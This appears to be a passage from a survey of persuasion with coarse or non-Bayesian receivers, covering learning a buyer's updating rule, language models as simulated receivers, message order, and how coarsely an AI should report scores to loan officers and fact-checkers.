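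Slight uncertainty about a category border is just as harmless, because the shop can aim slightly higher. Uncertainty about a representative belief can be much worse. At a price of 0.5, the shop sells to the usual buyer with probability 0.9, but if the buyer's "medium" belief is really 0.499, the shop sells nothing with the same scheme. A price set without regard to categories would rarely be so close to a representative belief, but a shop that knows the categories earns most by setting its price exactly equal to one. It should leave a margin there too, since cutting the price to 0.49 costs it only 0.009 per visitor.

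### Learning from purchases

A shop that deals with the same buyer many times can learn how the buyer reacts. Pan and colleagues study this problem for a receiver who moves a fixed share α of the way from the prior to the Bayesian posterior. The sender doesn't know α. In each of T rounds, a new state is drawn from the same prior, the sender commits to a scheme, and the receiver acts. The sender sees the action but not the belief behind it. The sender's *regret* is the total payoff it loses compared with a sender who knew α from the start.

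With a prior of 0.3 and an action threshold of 0.5, the buyer purchases once the posterior reaches 0.3 + 0.2/α. If α is 0.5, this cutoff is 0.7 and the best chance of a sale is about 0.43. A shop that tests a posterior of 0.8 still sells with probability 0.375, so it loses only about 0.05 expected sales per round. A shop that tests 0.63 sells nothing and loses the full 0.43. Aiming too high therefore loses much less than aiming too low, just as a seller loses less by setting a price slightly too low than slightly too high.

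Binary search ignores this difference. It tests the midpoint of the range of possible values of α, halving the range each time, and its regret grows in proportion to log T. Pan and colleagues' *safe exploration* starts from the cautious end and moves towards the cutoff in equal steps until the buyer refuses. The refusal shows that α lies within the last step, so the sender then searches that step using a new step size, the square of the old one. The sizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, so six phases are enough to find α to within a millionth, while binary search needs about 20 halvings.

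Later phases contain more steps, but each step adds less regret. If the range has length L and the step size is L², a phase has at most about 1/L cautious tests, each of which adds regret at most proportional to L. Every phase therefore adds about the same regret, even including the one refusal it may contain. The number of phases grows only as log log T, and so does the total regret. Pan and colleagues prove that no method's regret can grow more slowly, and they extend the algorithm to any finite number of states and actions.

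The paper leaves other updating rules as an open question. The same search should work for a coarse buyer facing one price and two states. There is still a single cutoff, the lower border of the first category that leads to a purchase, and aiming above it still loses the shop less than aiming below it. The shop can start from full disclosure, because a buyer who isn't persuaded by proof won't be persuaded by anything weaker.

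But what the shop learns about the three-category buyer at one price may be useless at another. Once the shop knows α, it can calculate the partial updater's cutoff for every price, but for the three-category buyer it must discover two borders and two representative beliefs besides the prior. Sales at a price of 0.4 reveal the border at 1/3, but not that "medium" means 0.5. The shop learns this only by raising the price until the buyer refuses, and it must then search for the border at 2/3 from the beginning.

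With three or more states, the shop would also have to learn the shapes of the categories. Pan and colleagues' algorithm relies on known directions for the borders between actions. The directions are known in their setting because the receiver's payoffs determine them, and α only shifts the borders. A coarse receiver's borders can run in any direction, and the posteriors that lead to a purchase can even form two separate regions, as in the warranty example.

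### Asking a simulated buyer

A shop loses sales when it experiments on real buyers, so it might prefer to experiment on a model of the buyer. In *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation*, Harris, Immorlica and colleagues (2023) let the sender ask an *oracle* a fixed number of questions. The oracle could be a language model, a program trained on purchase histories or a focus group. Each question describes a scheme and a message, and the oracle answers whether the receiver would act.

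Their receivers are rational but have private information about the product, so some are easier to persuade than others. With two states and two actions, the sender can rank all types of receiver by how strong a message they need. Each question then sets a threshold in this ranking, with the types on one side answering yes and the rest no. The answer leaves a range of neighbouring types, for which the sender never needs more than two messages.

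The best sequence of questions does not always split the types in half, because some distinctions increase sales more than others. Harris and colleagues find the best sequence by dynamic programming, in time polynomial in the number of types. Their results extend to oracles that make mistakes. If the sender can ask more general questions, finding the best sequence becomes NP-complete, so no efficient method is known.

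Coarse buyers with different borders can be ranked in the same way. In the example with two possible borders, the shop only needs to ask whether the buyer would purchase at a posterior of 1/3. The answer raises the chance of a sale by 0.15r if r is at most 5/6, and by 0.75(1 − r) if r is higher. The largest gain is 0.125, at r = 5/6, where the shop would otherwise be undecided. The gain is close to zero when the shop is almost sure of the border.

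### Language models as stand-ins for people

An oracle is useful only if it reacts as the real receiver would. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can follow a given rule for updating beliefs. The test used trial records from 1674 to 1913 from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A separate language model split each trial into pieces of evidence and rated their strength, and crowdworkers largely agreed with its ratings. The tested models then played the court, read the evidence in three rounds and decided whether to convict.

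The researchers described several rules in the prompts, including partial updating towards a reference belief and *Grether's rule*, which raises the prior odds and the likelihood ratio to powers that may differ from 1, giving them too much or too little weight. The larger models changed their verdicts in the direction each rule predicted. In the first round, with the most incriminating evidence first, GPT-5 convicted 87% of the time under Bayes' rule and 26% under partial updating. With the order reversed, the figures were 22% and 2.5%. Small models such as Llama-3.1-8B followed the rules unreliably.

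After the first round, the verdicts under the two orders can reasonably differ, because the court has seen different evidence. Once all the evidence is in, a Bayesian should reach the same verdict whatever the order. Cheng and colleagues report that every model they tested departed from this, even when the prompt told it to follow Bayes' rule. A shop that used such a model to test the order of its messages might be measuring how the model responds to order rather than how its customers do. The tested models all date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may follow instructions more closely.

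Cheng and colleagues trained three of the small models by rewarding them for giving the belief that the rule implied, then tested them on parameter values outside the training range. The average error fell by 26.5%. The error of the best model, Qwen-2.5-7B, fell from 0.27 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of 0.17 is still about half the width of the "medium" category, so a shop could not use this model to distinguish a border at 1/3 from one at 0.4.

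Cheng and colleagues also compared the simulations with real verdicts from 446 court sessions and 56,623 cases. They fitted Grether's rule to each session's judge and put the result in the prompt. For the stronger models, this improved the match with the real verdicts by roughly 4.7% to 9.1% over a prompt that only described a persona. This suggests that a numerical description of how someone updates their beliefs adds information that a description of their character lacks, though the fit depends on a language model's ratings of centuries-old evidence.

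Simulated receivers can also train senders. Small models trained on a mixture of receivers changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only on Bayesian ones, even when the receiver was GPT-5-mini, which was not used in training. However, none of the rules in the study sorts beliefs into categories. Partial updating and Grether's rule both turn a small change in the evidence into a small change in belief, so training on them does not reward a sender for aiming for a border between categories.

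### The same evidence in a different order

When a buyer receives several messages, what they remember from one message to the next matters. Jakobsen distinguishes two kinds of coarse receiver. One *pools* all the evidence so far and then finds the category of the resulting posterior. The other updates *sequentially*, keeping only the representative belief from last time and using it as the new prior.

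Suppose the usual buyer reads two reviews of a product, with likelihood ratios of 1.2 and 2.1. A sequential buyer who reads the weaker review first goes from 0.3 to 0.34, just inside the "medium" category, and rounds it up to 0.5. The second review then takes them to 0.68, just inside "high", and they round it up to 5/6. If they read the stronger review first, they go from 0.3 to 0.47, which they round to 0.5. The weaker review then takes them to 0.55, which they round back to 0.5.

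A buyer who pools the reviews reaches a posterior of 0.52 in either order and acts on a belief of 0.5. At a price of 0.6, the sequential buyer buys only if the weaker review comes first. In that order, the two reviews shift the buyer's belief as much as a likelihood ratio of about 11.7 should, although their combined ratio is 2.52.

Jakobsen proves that the order of messages never affects pooled coarse updating, and gives a simple test for when it affects sequential updating. Order matters if some message keeps a person at one representative belief and also moves them to that belief from another, provided that neither belief rules out any state. The weaker review does this, since it keeps the buyer at 0.5 and also moves them from 0.3 to 0.5. The result can also depend on how messages are grouped. A sequential buyer at 0.3 could read a thousand reviews with a ratio of 1.1 one by one and stay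 at 0.3, whereas a buyer who pooled them would reach "medium" after two and "high" after 17.

Order effects alone don't prove that someone thinks in categories. Azrieli and Das (2026), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, cite a 2011 experiment by Hoffman and colleagues in which the order of the signals often changed people's final beliefs, and they show that partial updating also causes order effects. But the effect of partial updating can be very small. A buyer who moves halfway to the posterior after each of the two reviews ends at about 0.41 in either order. A jump from 0.5 to 5/6 would be much stronger evidence of categories, particularly if it disappeared when the experimenter made the first review slightly weaker.

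### Where a long series of messages leads

A Bayesian who reads enough informative reviews becomes almost certain of the truth. A coarse buyer who pools the reviews ends at the representative belief of the category containing the truth, as long as that category also contains all beliefs close to certainty. For the usual buyer, that belief is 5/6 if the product is good and 0.3 if it is bad.

A sequential buyer may never learn anything more after the first favourable review. Suppose each review is right 60% of the time, so a favourable one has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The first favourable review moves the buyer from 0.3 to "medium", which the buyer then treats as 0.5. One more review moves the posterior to 0.6 or 0.4, and both are still "medium". The buyer therefore stays at "medium" permanently, whatever the quality of the product.

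When reviews are right 75% of the time, by contrast, each one can move the buyer to a neighbouring category, so the buyer never settles on one. If the product is good, the buyer spends about 69% of the time at "high", 23% at "medium" and 8% at "low". Jakobsen notes that coarse beliefs that are updated sequentially need not converge to the truth, or converge at all.

In the distorted-signals account, people mishear the message and then apply Bayes' rule. Over a series of messages, the buyer's belief is no longer confined to three values, because each misheard message multiplies the exact odds the buyer held before. The buyer's final belief therefore doesn't depend on the order of the messages, though it does depend on how they are grouped.

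| Buyer | Ratio 1.2, then 2.1 | Ratio 2.1, then 1.2 | Both in one message | Many 60%-accurate reviews, good product | Many 60%-accurate reviews, bad product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | near 1 | near 0 |
| Coarse, pools the history | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5/6 | 0.3 |
| Coarse, sequential | 5/6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mishears each message | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | near 1 | near 1 |

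The last buyer becomes certain that even a bad product is good, because they treat each favourable review as if its ratio were 7/3 and don't notice the unfavourable ones. Jakobsen proves that beliefs formed this way always converge, though possibly to the wrong state. Jakobsen also gives an example in which four messages in five favour the true state, but the person notices only the remaining fifth and eventually becomes certain of the wrong state. An experimenter could therefore use long series of weak messages to distinguish the two accounts.

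### Selling in several steps

The shop can use a sequential buyer's forgetfulness. At a price of 0.6, a single message has to raise the posterior to 2/3, and the shop sells 45 products in 100. With two messages, it can first recommend all 30 good products and 60 of the 70 bad ones. The posterior is then 1/3, and the buyer moves to 0.5. The shop sends a second message for the 30 good products and 30 of those 60 bad ones. This message raises the buyer's belief from 0.5 to a posterior of 2/3, so the buyer acts on 5/6 and buys all 60 products recommended twice. Half of them are bad, and the buyer loses 0.06 on average instead of gaining 0.03 as with a single message.

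The shop's messages have proved that the remaining 40 products are all bad, but this buyer cannot hold a belief below 0.3. The buyer's belief about them therefore returns to the prior, and the shop can repeat both steps. Each attempt sells three-sevenths of the remaining bad products, so total sales rise to 77 after the second attempt and 87 after the third, and approach 100 with further attempts.

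The same strategy works on any sequential coarse receiver with finitely many representative beliefs, as long as none of them is a certainty and at least one leads to a purchase. The effect of bad news is never permanent, and a bad product always has some chance of producing a message strong enough to raise the receiver's belief again. The result depends on taking the model literally, though, since a real buyer would probably remember that the shop had already tried three times.

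A buyer who pools the history avoids the danger. Their final belief depends only on the Bayesian posterior from all the messages together, and these posteriors still average to the prior. The shop therefore sells this buyer at most 45 products in 100, however many messages it sends.

### When timing matters for other receivers

Azrieli and Das show that sequences of messages also help senders persuade receivers who update smoothly. In their version of the court example, the judge starts with a 25% belief in guilt, convicts at 50% and moves halfway to the Bayesian posterior. With one message, the prosecutor can get a conviction a third of the time. But even proof of innocence leaves the judge with a 12.5% belief in guilt, so the prosecutor can keep ordering tests until enough false results lead to a conviction.

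When the defendant is innocent, further evidence cannot raise the judge's average belief in guilt above the initial 25%, so that belief can reach 50% for at most half of innocent defendants. This prosecutor can therefore win at most 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5% of cases. The shop has no such limit, because the coarse buyer's average belief that a bad product is good can rise. The shop's first message alone raises it from 0.3 to about 0.47.

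Azrieli and Das prove a result for problems with two actions and a sender who cares only about the action. It uses three conditions. A receiver's beliefs are *interior* if the receiver never rules out any state. *Eventual learning* means that repeated evidence for the same posterior brings the receiver's belief ever closer to it. *Weak Bayes plausibility* means that the beliefs a scheme can produce never all lie on the same side of the prior. If beliefs are interior and eventual learning holds, the sender gains from a sequence of messages in every such problem exactly when weak Bayes plausibility also holds.

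The three-category buyer satisfies the first condition, and satisfies the third at each of the three beliefs they can hold. They fail the second, because no amount of proof raises their belief above 5/6. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this buyer, and its conclusion fails at a price of 0.9, where no sequence of messages leads to a sale. An honest adviser can use repetition to overcome partial updating, but not a missing category. At the same price, a buyer who moves halfway to the correct belief each time would reach 0.65, 0.825 and then 0.91 after three proofs that the product is good, and would buy.

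Kobayashi finds that timing is irrelevant in every problem exactly when the receiver's updating is *divisible*, meaning that they reach the same belief whether they process two messages together or one after the other. Bayes' rule is divisible, and so is Grether's rule if the receiver gives the prior its proper weight, even if they overweight or underweight new evidence.

Receivers who underweight the prior are not divisible, and a sender can benefit from sending them an empty message, one that contains no information. Suppose the shop's buyer has an action threshold of 0.5 and takes the square root of the prior odds at every update. With one message, the shop can sell with probability 0.76. If it sends an empty message first, the buyer's belief moves from 0.3 to 0.40, and the chance of a sale after the next message rises to 0.87. As the shop sends more empty messages first, the chance of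 a sale approaches 1. Kobayashi regards such outcomes as unnatural in some settings and suggests limiting the number of steps or using other updating rules.

Empty messages have no effect on the coarse buyer, whose current belief is always a representative one. But this buyer does not meet two conditions of Kobayashi's theorems, which require that beliefs change continuously with the Bayesian posterior and that the updating rule be one-to-one. Kobayashi calls these conditions technical but natural, and the partial updating and Grether rules satisfy both. For coarse receivers, whether timing matters has to be worked out case by case. For the shop, it depends on whether the buyer remembers the evidence or only the category.

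## How many levels an AI should report, and where to cut them

A bank that gives its loan officers an AI score wants them to approve the right loans, so it has no reason to exploit their mistakes. It still has to choose whether to show them the exact probability that an applicant will repay, a few levels such as "low", "medium" and "high", or just a recommendation to approve or deny. A rational officer does best with the exact probability. An officer who holds beliefs in a few categories may do better with fewer levels, as in the four-score example, but only if the bank puts the cuts in the right places. The bank seldom knows its officers' categories, and the officers may have information about an applicant that the AI lacks.

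### Pooling the cases in dispute

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes dividing an AI's scores into a few intervals and telling the user only which interval a case falls in. In the paper's model, a loan officer forms an impression of an application, receives a message about the AI's score, and approves or denies the loan. The officer wants the same outcome as the bank but might not update by Bayes' rule. The model assumes only that better news never makes the officer more pessimistic and that beliefs change smoothly.

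Suppose a group of applications all give the officer the same impression. The AI takes that impression into account and gives them scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.55 and 0.75. These scores are equally common, so the prior is 0.4. Both kinds of mistake are equally bad, so the officer should approve at 0.5 or above. But this officer distrusts the AI and moves only halfway from the prior to the Bayesian posterior.

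| Score | Belief after the exact score | Decision | Belief after one of two levels | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | deny | 0.275 | deny |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | deny | 0.275 | deny |
| 0.55 | 0.475 | deny | 0.525 | approve |
| 0.75 | 0.575 | approve | 0.525 | approve |

When the bank reports exact scores, the officer and a Bayesian disagree only about applications that score 0.55. Dreyfuss and Hoong call such a set of cases a *disagreement region*. If the bank sends the same message for the two higher scores, the officer approves applications with either score, and the share of correct decisions rises from 72.5% to 75%. The shop used the same technique when it recommended bad products along with good ones, but the loans the bank adds are worth approving.

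Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the bank knows the officer's impression, a two-level message is best, and that it beats the exact score whenever the officer's updating differs from Bayes' rule. If the officer is too cautious, a message that covers only the scores they would approve anyway leaves their belief above the action threshold, so the bank can add some of the disputed cases. If it can add all of them without pushing the belief below the threshold, the officer decides exactly as a Bayesian would. If the officer distrusts the AI more strongly, the bank has to set the cut higher and gets only some of the disputed cases approved.

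An officer who trusts the AI too much is easier to help, at least if they would deny the loan without its advice. They still deny it after a "no", and a "yes" is more than enough to make them approve it.

The proof does not cover coarse receivers, whose beliefs jump at category borders, and its conclusion can fail for them. In the four-score example, no message would have made the buyer pay 0.87.

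### One cut for every officer

In practice, the bank doesn't know what impression each application has made, so it has to choose a single cut, with "yes" for scores above it and "no" for scores below. Officers with a very good impression approve even after a "no", and officers with a very bad one deny even after a "yes". Only those in between follow the AI.

Raising the cut slightly switches applications at the cut from "yes" to "no", which changes the decisions of every officer who follows the AI. It also makes both messages more favourable, because "yes" now covers only higher scores and "no" includes some higher scores than before. So some officers who used to deny every loan now approve after a "yes", and some who used to deny after a "no" now approve every loan.

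If this change in who follows the AI is small, and those who follow have typical impressions, the best place to cut is close to where the AI's score alone would justify approval. Dreyfuss and Hoong call this the *AI-only boundary*. If a bad loan loses L and a good loan earns G, approval breaks even at a repayment probability of

L / (L + G).

With equal stakes the cut is at 0.5. If a bad loan loses four times what a good one earns, it is at 0.8.

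Their Proposition 3 limits the error of this rule. Let r₁ and r₀ be the lowest and highest impressions at which an officer follows the AI, g the density of officers with a given impression when the score is at the cut t, and v the true average payoff from approving. Suppose that, at the AI-only boundary, some small number ε satisfies both

|r′ⱼ(t)| × g(rⱼ(t)) ≤ ε, for j = 0 and 1, and

|average v among officers who follow − average v among all officers| ≤ ε.

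Then the best cut is at most Cε away, where C is a constant, if the bank's payoff is a smooth, concave function of the cut. The first condition limits how many officers start or stop following the AI as the cut moves, and the second limits how much the officers who follow it differ from the rest. If the officers' impressions add nothing to the AI's score, the second condition holds exactly, because approving is worth the same whatever the officer thinks.

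The proposition doesn't give the size of C, and it compares two-level messages only with one another. Pooling corrects some decisions but introduces errors in others, so Dreyfuss and Hoong leave the question of whether the best cut beats the exact score to an experiment.

Categories could also violate the first condition. If many officers had a category border at 2/3, and the average score behind a "yes" was just above 2/3, a tiny change in the cut could make all of them stop following a "yes". The rule is safer when officers' borders differ, because then only a few change their behaviour at a time.

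### What 149 loan specialists did

In *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2024) tested the rule in October and November 2024. They had planned for 300 participants, and 149 completed the experiment. All worked in the United States as loan officers, underwriters or processors, with an average of 12 years' experience. The participants judged real loan applications to Home Credit, an international lender, whose records showed who had repaid on time.

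After ten practice cases, each specialist judged ten applications under each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they saw only the application, in another they also saw the AI's exact probability of repayment, and in the other three they also saw whether the AI's score was above or below a cut set at 30, 50 or 70. They learned how the AI worked and how accurate it was, and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. Since both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best cut in theory was 50.

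| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Exact probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |

Approving every loan would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the AI would have been right 82% of the time. The message cut at 50 closed about a third of the gap between specialists who saw the exact probability and someone who always followed the AI. Its advantage of 4 points has a standard error of 1.7, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points. Adjusting for differences between applications lowers the estimate to 2.9 points.

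The other two cuts did no better than the exact probability, and with a cut at 70, the specialists were barely more accurate than if they had approved everything. An arbitrary cut can therefore discard most of the useful information in the AI's prediction.

The specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. They tended to follow the message cut at 50 if their own estimate of the chance of repayment was between about 40% and 90%, and to override it otherwise. Most approved a loan when they put that chance above 50% and denied it when they put it below, so their errors came mainly from their beliefs rather than from how they acted on them. The message helped most by getting them to approve good loans they would otherwise have denied.

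They also took 42.6 seconds to decide each application, about 7% less time than with the exact probability. This saving is small, but it could add up for a bank that handles thousands of applications.

At the end, the specialists chose which kind of help they wanted for further cases. The exact probability got 69 votes, a two-level message 45, and no AI 35. Those who chose the two-level message would have given up 3.8 cents of the 10-cent bonus per case for it. But people were poor judges of what suited them. Among those who had scored best with one of the two-level messages, half asked for the exact probability and only 31% for two levels. Ten cases per condition are too few to establish what suits any one person, so some of the mismatch may be chance. When asked where they would put the cut, many specialists chose a point above 50, though the cut at 70 had given the worst results.

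Some groups gained much more than others. Men and women were both right about 64–65% of the time without AI, but the message with its cutoff at 50 raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6. Less experienced specialists started 8 points behind the others, and AI help closed about half of that gap. Specialists who thought they knew little that the AI didn't know gained 7.4 points, while the rest gained 4.2.

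Dreyfuss and Hoong therefore estimated how each specialist makes decisions and predicted which cut would suit them. They would move 30% of the specialists to a cut at 70 and 15% to a cut at 30, and they predict that personal cuts would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. This forecast comes from a model fitted to ten decisions per person in each condition. In *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025), they registered a second experiment to test it with 200 to 300 loan staff. Half would get personal cuts, and the rest would get either the universal cut or a display that did well on average in the first stage.

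The first experiment tests coarse messages, but its results do not show that the specialists had coarse beliefs. Hearing only that a score is above 50 might help someone who treats every score from 40 to 60 as "medium". It might also help someone who responds smoothly to every score but trusts the AI too little, like the officer in the example above.

### Measuring the user's response first

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ask the same question without assuming any theory of how people update their beliefs. Their method requires measuring only one curve, V(x), the share of statements people classify correctly after seeing the AI's exact probability x that the statement is true.

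The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys. The wording must not matter, and a message that means "0.7" must lead to the same accuracy as one that means "either 0.5 or 0.9, equally likely". If this holds, V summarises everything about the user that matters for the design, including biases and laziness, which makes this a *sufficient-statistic* approach. Merging several scores into one level replaces them with their average, and the designer can read the resulting accuracy off the curve.

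If V is convex, merging scores never helps, so the AI should show the exact scores. Jakobsen's test for whether information can hurt a coarse receiver has the same form. If the AI may also decide some cases alone, the designer compares V(x) with the accuracy of the AI's own best guess, which is the larger of x and 1 − x.

In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of them true. They saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, but they could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of a further prize for accurate probabilities.

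The estimated curve was roughly convex. When the AI was completely uncertain, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI alone would have been right 50% of the time. When the AI gave a probability below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better to copy it. So Agarwal and colleagues predicted that the best system would let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and pass the rest to people, along with the AI's exact probability. In September they tested this system and four others on 2,000 new participants.

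| System | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see exact scores for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see no scores for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see exact scores | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

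The three levels had cuts at 0.40 and 0.68, and people who saw them did as well as people who saw exact scores. The 0.2-point difference is well within chance. Three levels lose so little because V is roughly three straight pieces, and merging scores within a piece leaves average accuracy unchanged.

Sharing scores mattered much less once the AI could decide the cases it was confident about itself. Sharing the exact scores as well added only 0.2 points, a difference that could again be due to chance.

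The predictions were furthest off for people without AI, who did better than predicted. Statements on which the AI was confident also seem to have been slightly easier for people, which the method's assumption doesn't account for. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the policies they found best would very probably remain best under a weaker assumption.

Their estimates also suggest that participants made too little use of the AI because they trusted their own research too much, though they gave the AI's probability roughly the right weight. Of the statements that participants called certainly false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight on the AI would raise it by only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided, but this did little harm to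 their judgements.

The August 2026 revision applies the same curve to a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which is right 86.4% of the time alone. People who saw its exact scores and made every decision would be right 83.0% of the time. The best mixed system would reach 86.7%, with people deciding on 13.9% of the statements. The calculation assumes that people respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old model's.

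### Why coarsening helped in one experiment and not the other

Well-placed levels did not do measurably worse than exact scores in either experiment. We need to explain why they did better for loans but only as well for fact-checking.

One likely reason is what the users themselves knew. The AI in the loan experiment used everything the specialists saw, so their impressions added nothing to its score. Any correctly cut message that made them follow the AI more often would therefore raise accuracy. The fact-checkers, unlike GPT-4o, could search the web, so pushing them to follow it would have replaced some good judgements with worse ones.

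Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that the overlap in information also breaks the assumption behind V. A specialist who hears only that a score is above 50 still has the application, which the score is partly based on, and can often tell a 55 from a 95. So their accuracy after that message may differ from their accuracy after seeing a single score equal to the average of those above 50.

The specialists and fact-checkers also saw different displays. The specialists read "Yes, this applicant's AI score is above 50", which sounds like advice, while the fact-checkers saw each level as a probability, such as 81%. The wording alone cannot explain the specialists' gain, because the messages cut at 30 and 70 used the same wording and did not help, but it may still have contributed once the cut was right.

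The average curve could also hide people who would gain from levels, because it can look roughly convex even if some individual curves have jumps. Agarwal and colleagues predicted little improvement from adapting the system to differences in people's comprehension, effort and early accuracy, but they did not look for category borders.

### When an accurate score is still hard to use

Both experiments used *calibrated* scores, meaning that about 60% of cases scored 0.6 turn out positive. A calibrated score can still mislead a user who has information of their own.

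Suppose an AI reports a 60% chance of repayment for two equally common kinds of loan application. The loan officer doubts the first kind, but 80% of those applicants repay, and finds the second kind promising, but only 40% of those applicants repay. The AI's score is calibrated, because 60% of all these applicants repay. But a sensible officer who approves a doubtful application at 60% will also approve a promising one at the same score. Approving both kinds is right 60% of the time, whereas approving the doubtful ones and rejecting the promising ones would be right 70% of the time.

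Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, build on their own 2023 theory of this problem. They measure it by the *maximum alignment error*, the largest value of

P(Y = 1 | a, h) − P(Y = 1 | a′, h′), where a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′.

Here a and a′ are values of the AI's confidence, h and h′ are values of the person's, and Y = 1 means that the outcome occurs. The error is positive if the outcome is less likely in one case than in another even though both the AI and the person are at least as confident in it. In the loan example, the error is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The 2023 theory shows that this error limits how well a rational person can do with the AI's help. The remedy is to calibrate the AI's confidence separately for each level of the person's confidence, so the AI would show 80% for the doubtful applications and 40% for the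 promising ones.

The 2025 experiment tested this with 703 people and a card game. Each round, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They stated their confidence, saw the AI's, and could then change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated for three groups, but the researchers varied which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, the researchers showed too many red cards when the pile held fewer red cards than the AI's confidence suggested, and too few when it held more.

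When people's first guess was not the best one, the two better-aligned groups ended on the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than the least aligned group. But the groups saw different samples of cards, so alignment was not the only difference between them. A fourth group saw cards chosen in the same way as the least aligned group's, but with recalibrated AI scores. Recalibration reduced the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and improved final guesses by about 2 points. The evidence for this improvement was strong in rounds where people started with the best guess and weak in the others.

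The gain is modest, but alignment matters for levels as well as for exact scores. In the loan example, a bank with a cut at 50 would say "yes" to both kinds of application, and moving the cut cannot separate them because they have the same score.

### Words, numbers and rounded numbers

An AI can report a level as a word, such as "likely", or as a number, such as 81%. In theory, the two reports are the same message if users know which scores the word covers. Otherwise users have to guess, and they may guess differently. Agarwal and colleagues showed probabilities to avoid this problem, so their success with three levels does not establish that the words "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true" would work as well.

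Numbers from a language model may be less exact than they look. Agarwal and colleagues calculated GPT-4o's score from the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false" as the next word. That score classified 73.3% of statements correctly. When they asked the model to state a probability, accuracy fell to 67.5%, barely above the 66% they would have got by calling every statement true. They note that stated probabilities often appear to be rounded, and that newer reasoning models don't give easy access to the underlying ones.

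A designer who shows users a language model's stated "70%" may be giving them a coarse category whose boundaries nobody chose. Checking how often cases marked 60%, 70% and 80% turn out positive would help the designer decide whether to show all three levels.

### Choosing the cuts

The loan experiment suggests basing the cut on the decision and placing it where the AI's score alone would justify acting. If users face different decisions, one cut will not be enough. Suppose an AI's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it advises buyers who face prices of 0.3 and 0.8. The coarse buyers have the categories from the four-score example, with borders at 1/3 and 2/3 and representative beliefs of 1/6, 0.5 and 5/6. The table shows each buyer's average gain.

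| What the AI shows | Price 0.3, rational | Price 0.3, coarse | Price 0.8, rational | Price 0.8, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.245 | 0.244 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Two levels, cut at 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 | −0.025 |
| Three levels, cuts at 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

A cut at each threshold gives every buyer as much as a rational buyer would get from exact scores. The compromise cut at 0.5 helps nobody and makes the coarse buyer at the higher price lose money. With many different thresholds, the designer would need so many levels that they might as well show the exact score.

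Even if the AI cuts at the right threshold, its message can fall on the wrong side of a category border. Cutting slightly higher gives a margin of safety and loses little of the buyer's gain. Suppose the price is 0.6, a coarse buyer's "high" category begins at 2/3, and the scores above 0.6 are spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.72. If the AI recommends everything above 0.6, the average recommended product has a score of 0.66, which the buyer regards as "medium", so the buyer ignores every recommendation. If the cut is at 0.64 instead, the average rises to 0.68 and the buyer follows them all. This leaves out a third of the worthwhile products, but the buyer still gets 89% of the possible gain because those products were barely worth buying.

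Some evidence suggests that people react most strongly near such borders. Graeber, Roth and Sammon (2026), in *Coarse categories in a complex world*, find that share prices respond to company earnings in an S-shaped pattern around category thresholds, and that the pattern is stronger for shares that are hard to value. Their experiments, which varied the difficulty of the problem, support the same conclusion for individual investors. Margins may therefore matter most when users find the decision hard.

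To leave a margin, the designer must know roughly where the borders are. Asking people where they want the cut is a poor way to find out, judging by the loan specialists who chose points above 50. People's decisions are better evidence, especially if the designer can run the tests for categories described earlier. Those tests need many decisions from each person, so they suit loan officers better than occasional shoppers. For people the designer knows little about, cutting at the decision threshold is a reasonable default.

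Users with knowledge of their own need to be able to disagree with the AI. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. A display that makes such officers follow the AI more often could make their decisions worse. In *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users*, Dieckow and Murena (2026) show in a toy environment that suggesting the best action for the task can leave users worse off than giving no help. They propose estimating which suggestions a user will accept and what the user will do after rejecting one.

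For these users, it is sensible to add an "uncertain" level between "yes" and "no". The fact-checkers contributed most when the AI was uncertain, and a yes-or-no message would not have shown them which cases those were. Officers should also know what information the AI used, so they can tell whether its assessment already included a given fact about the applicant.

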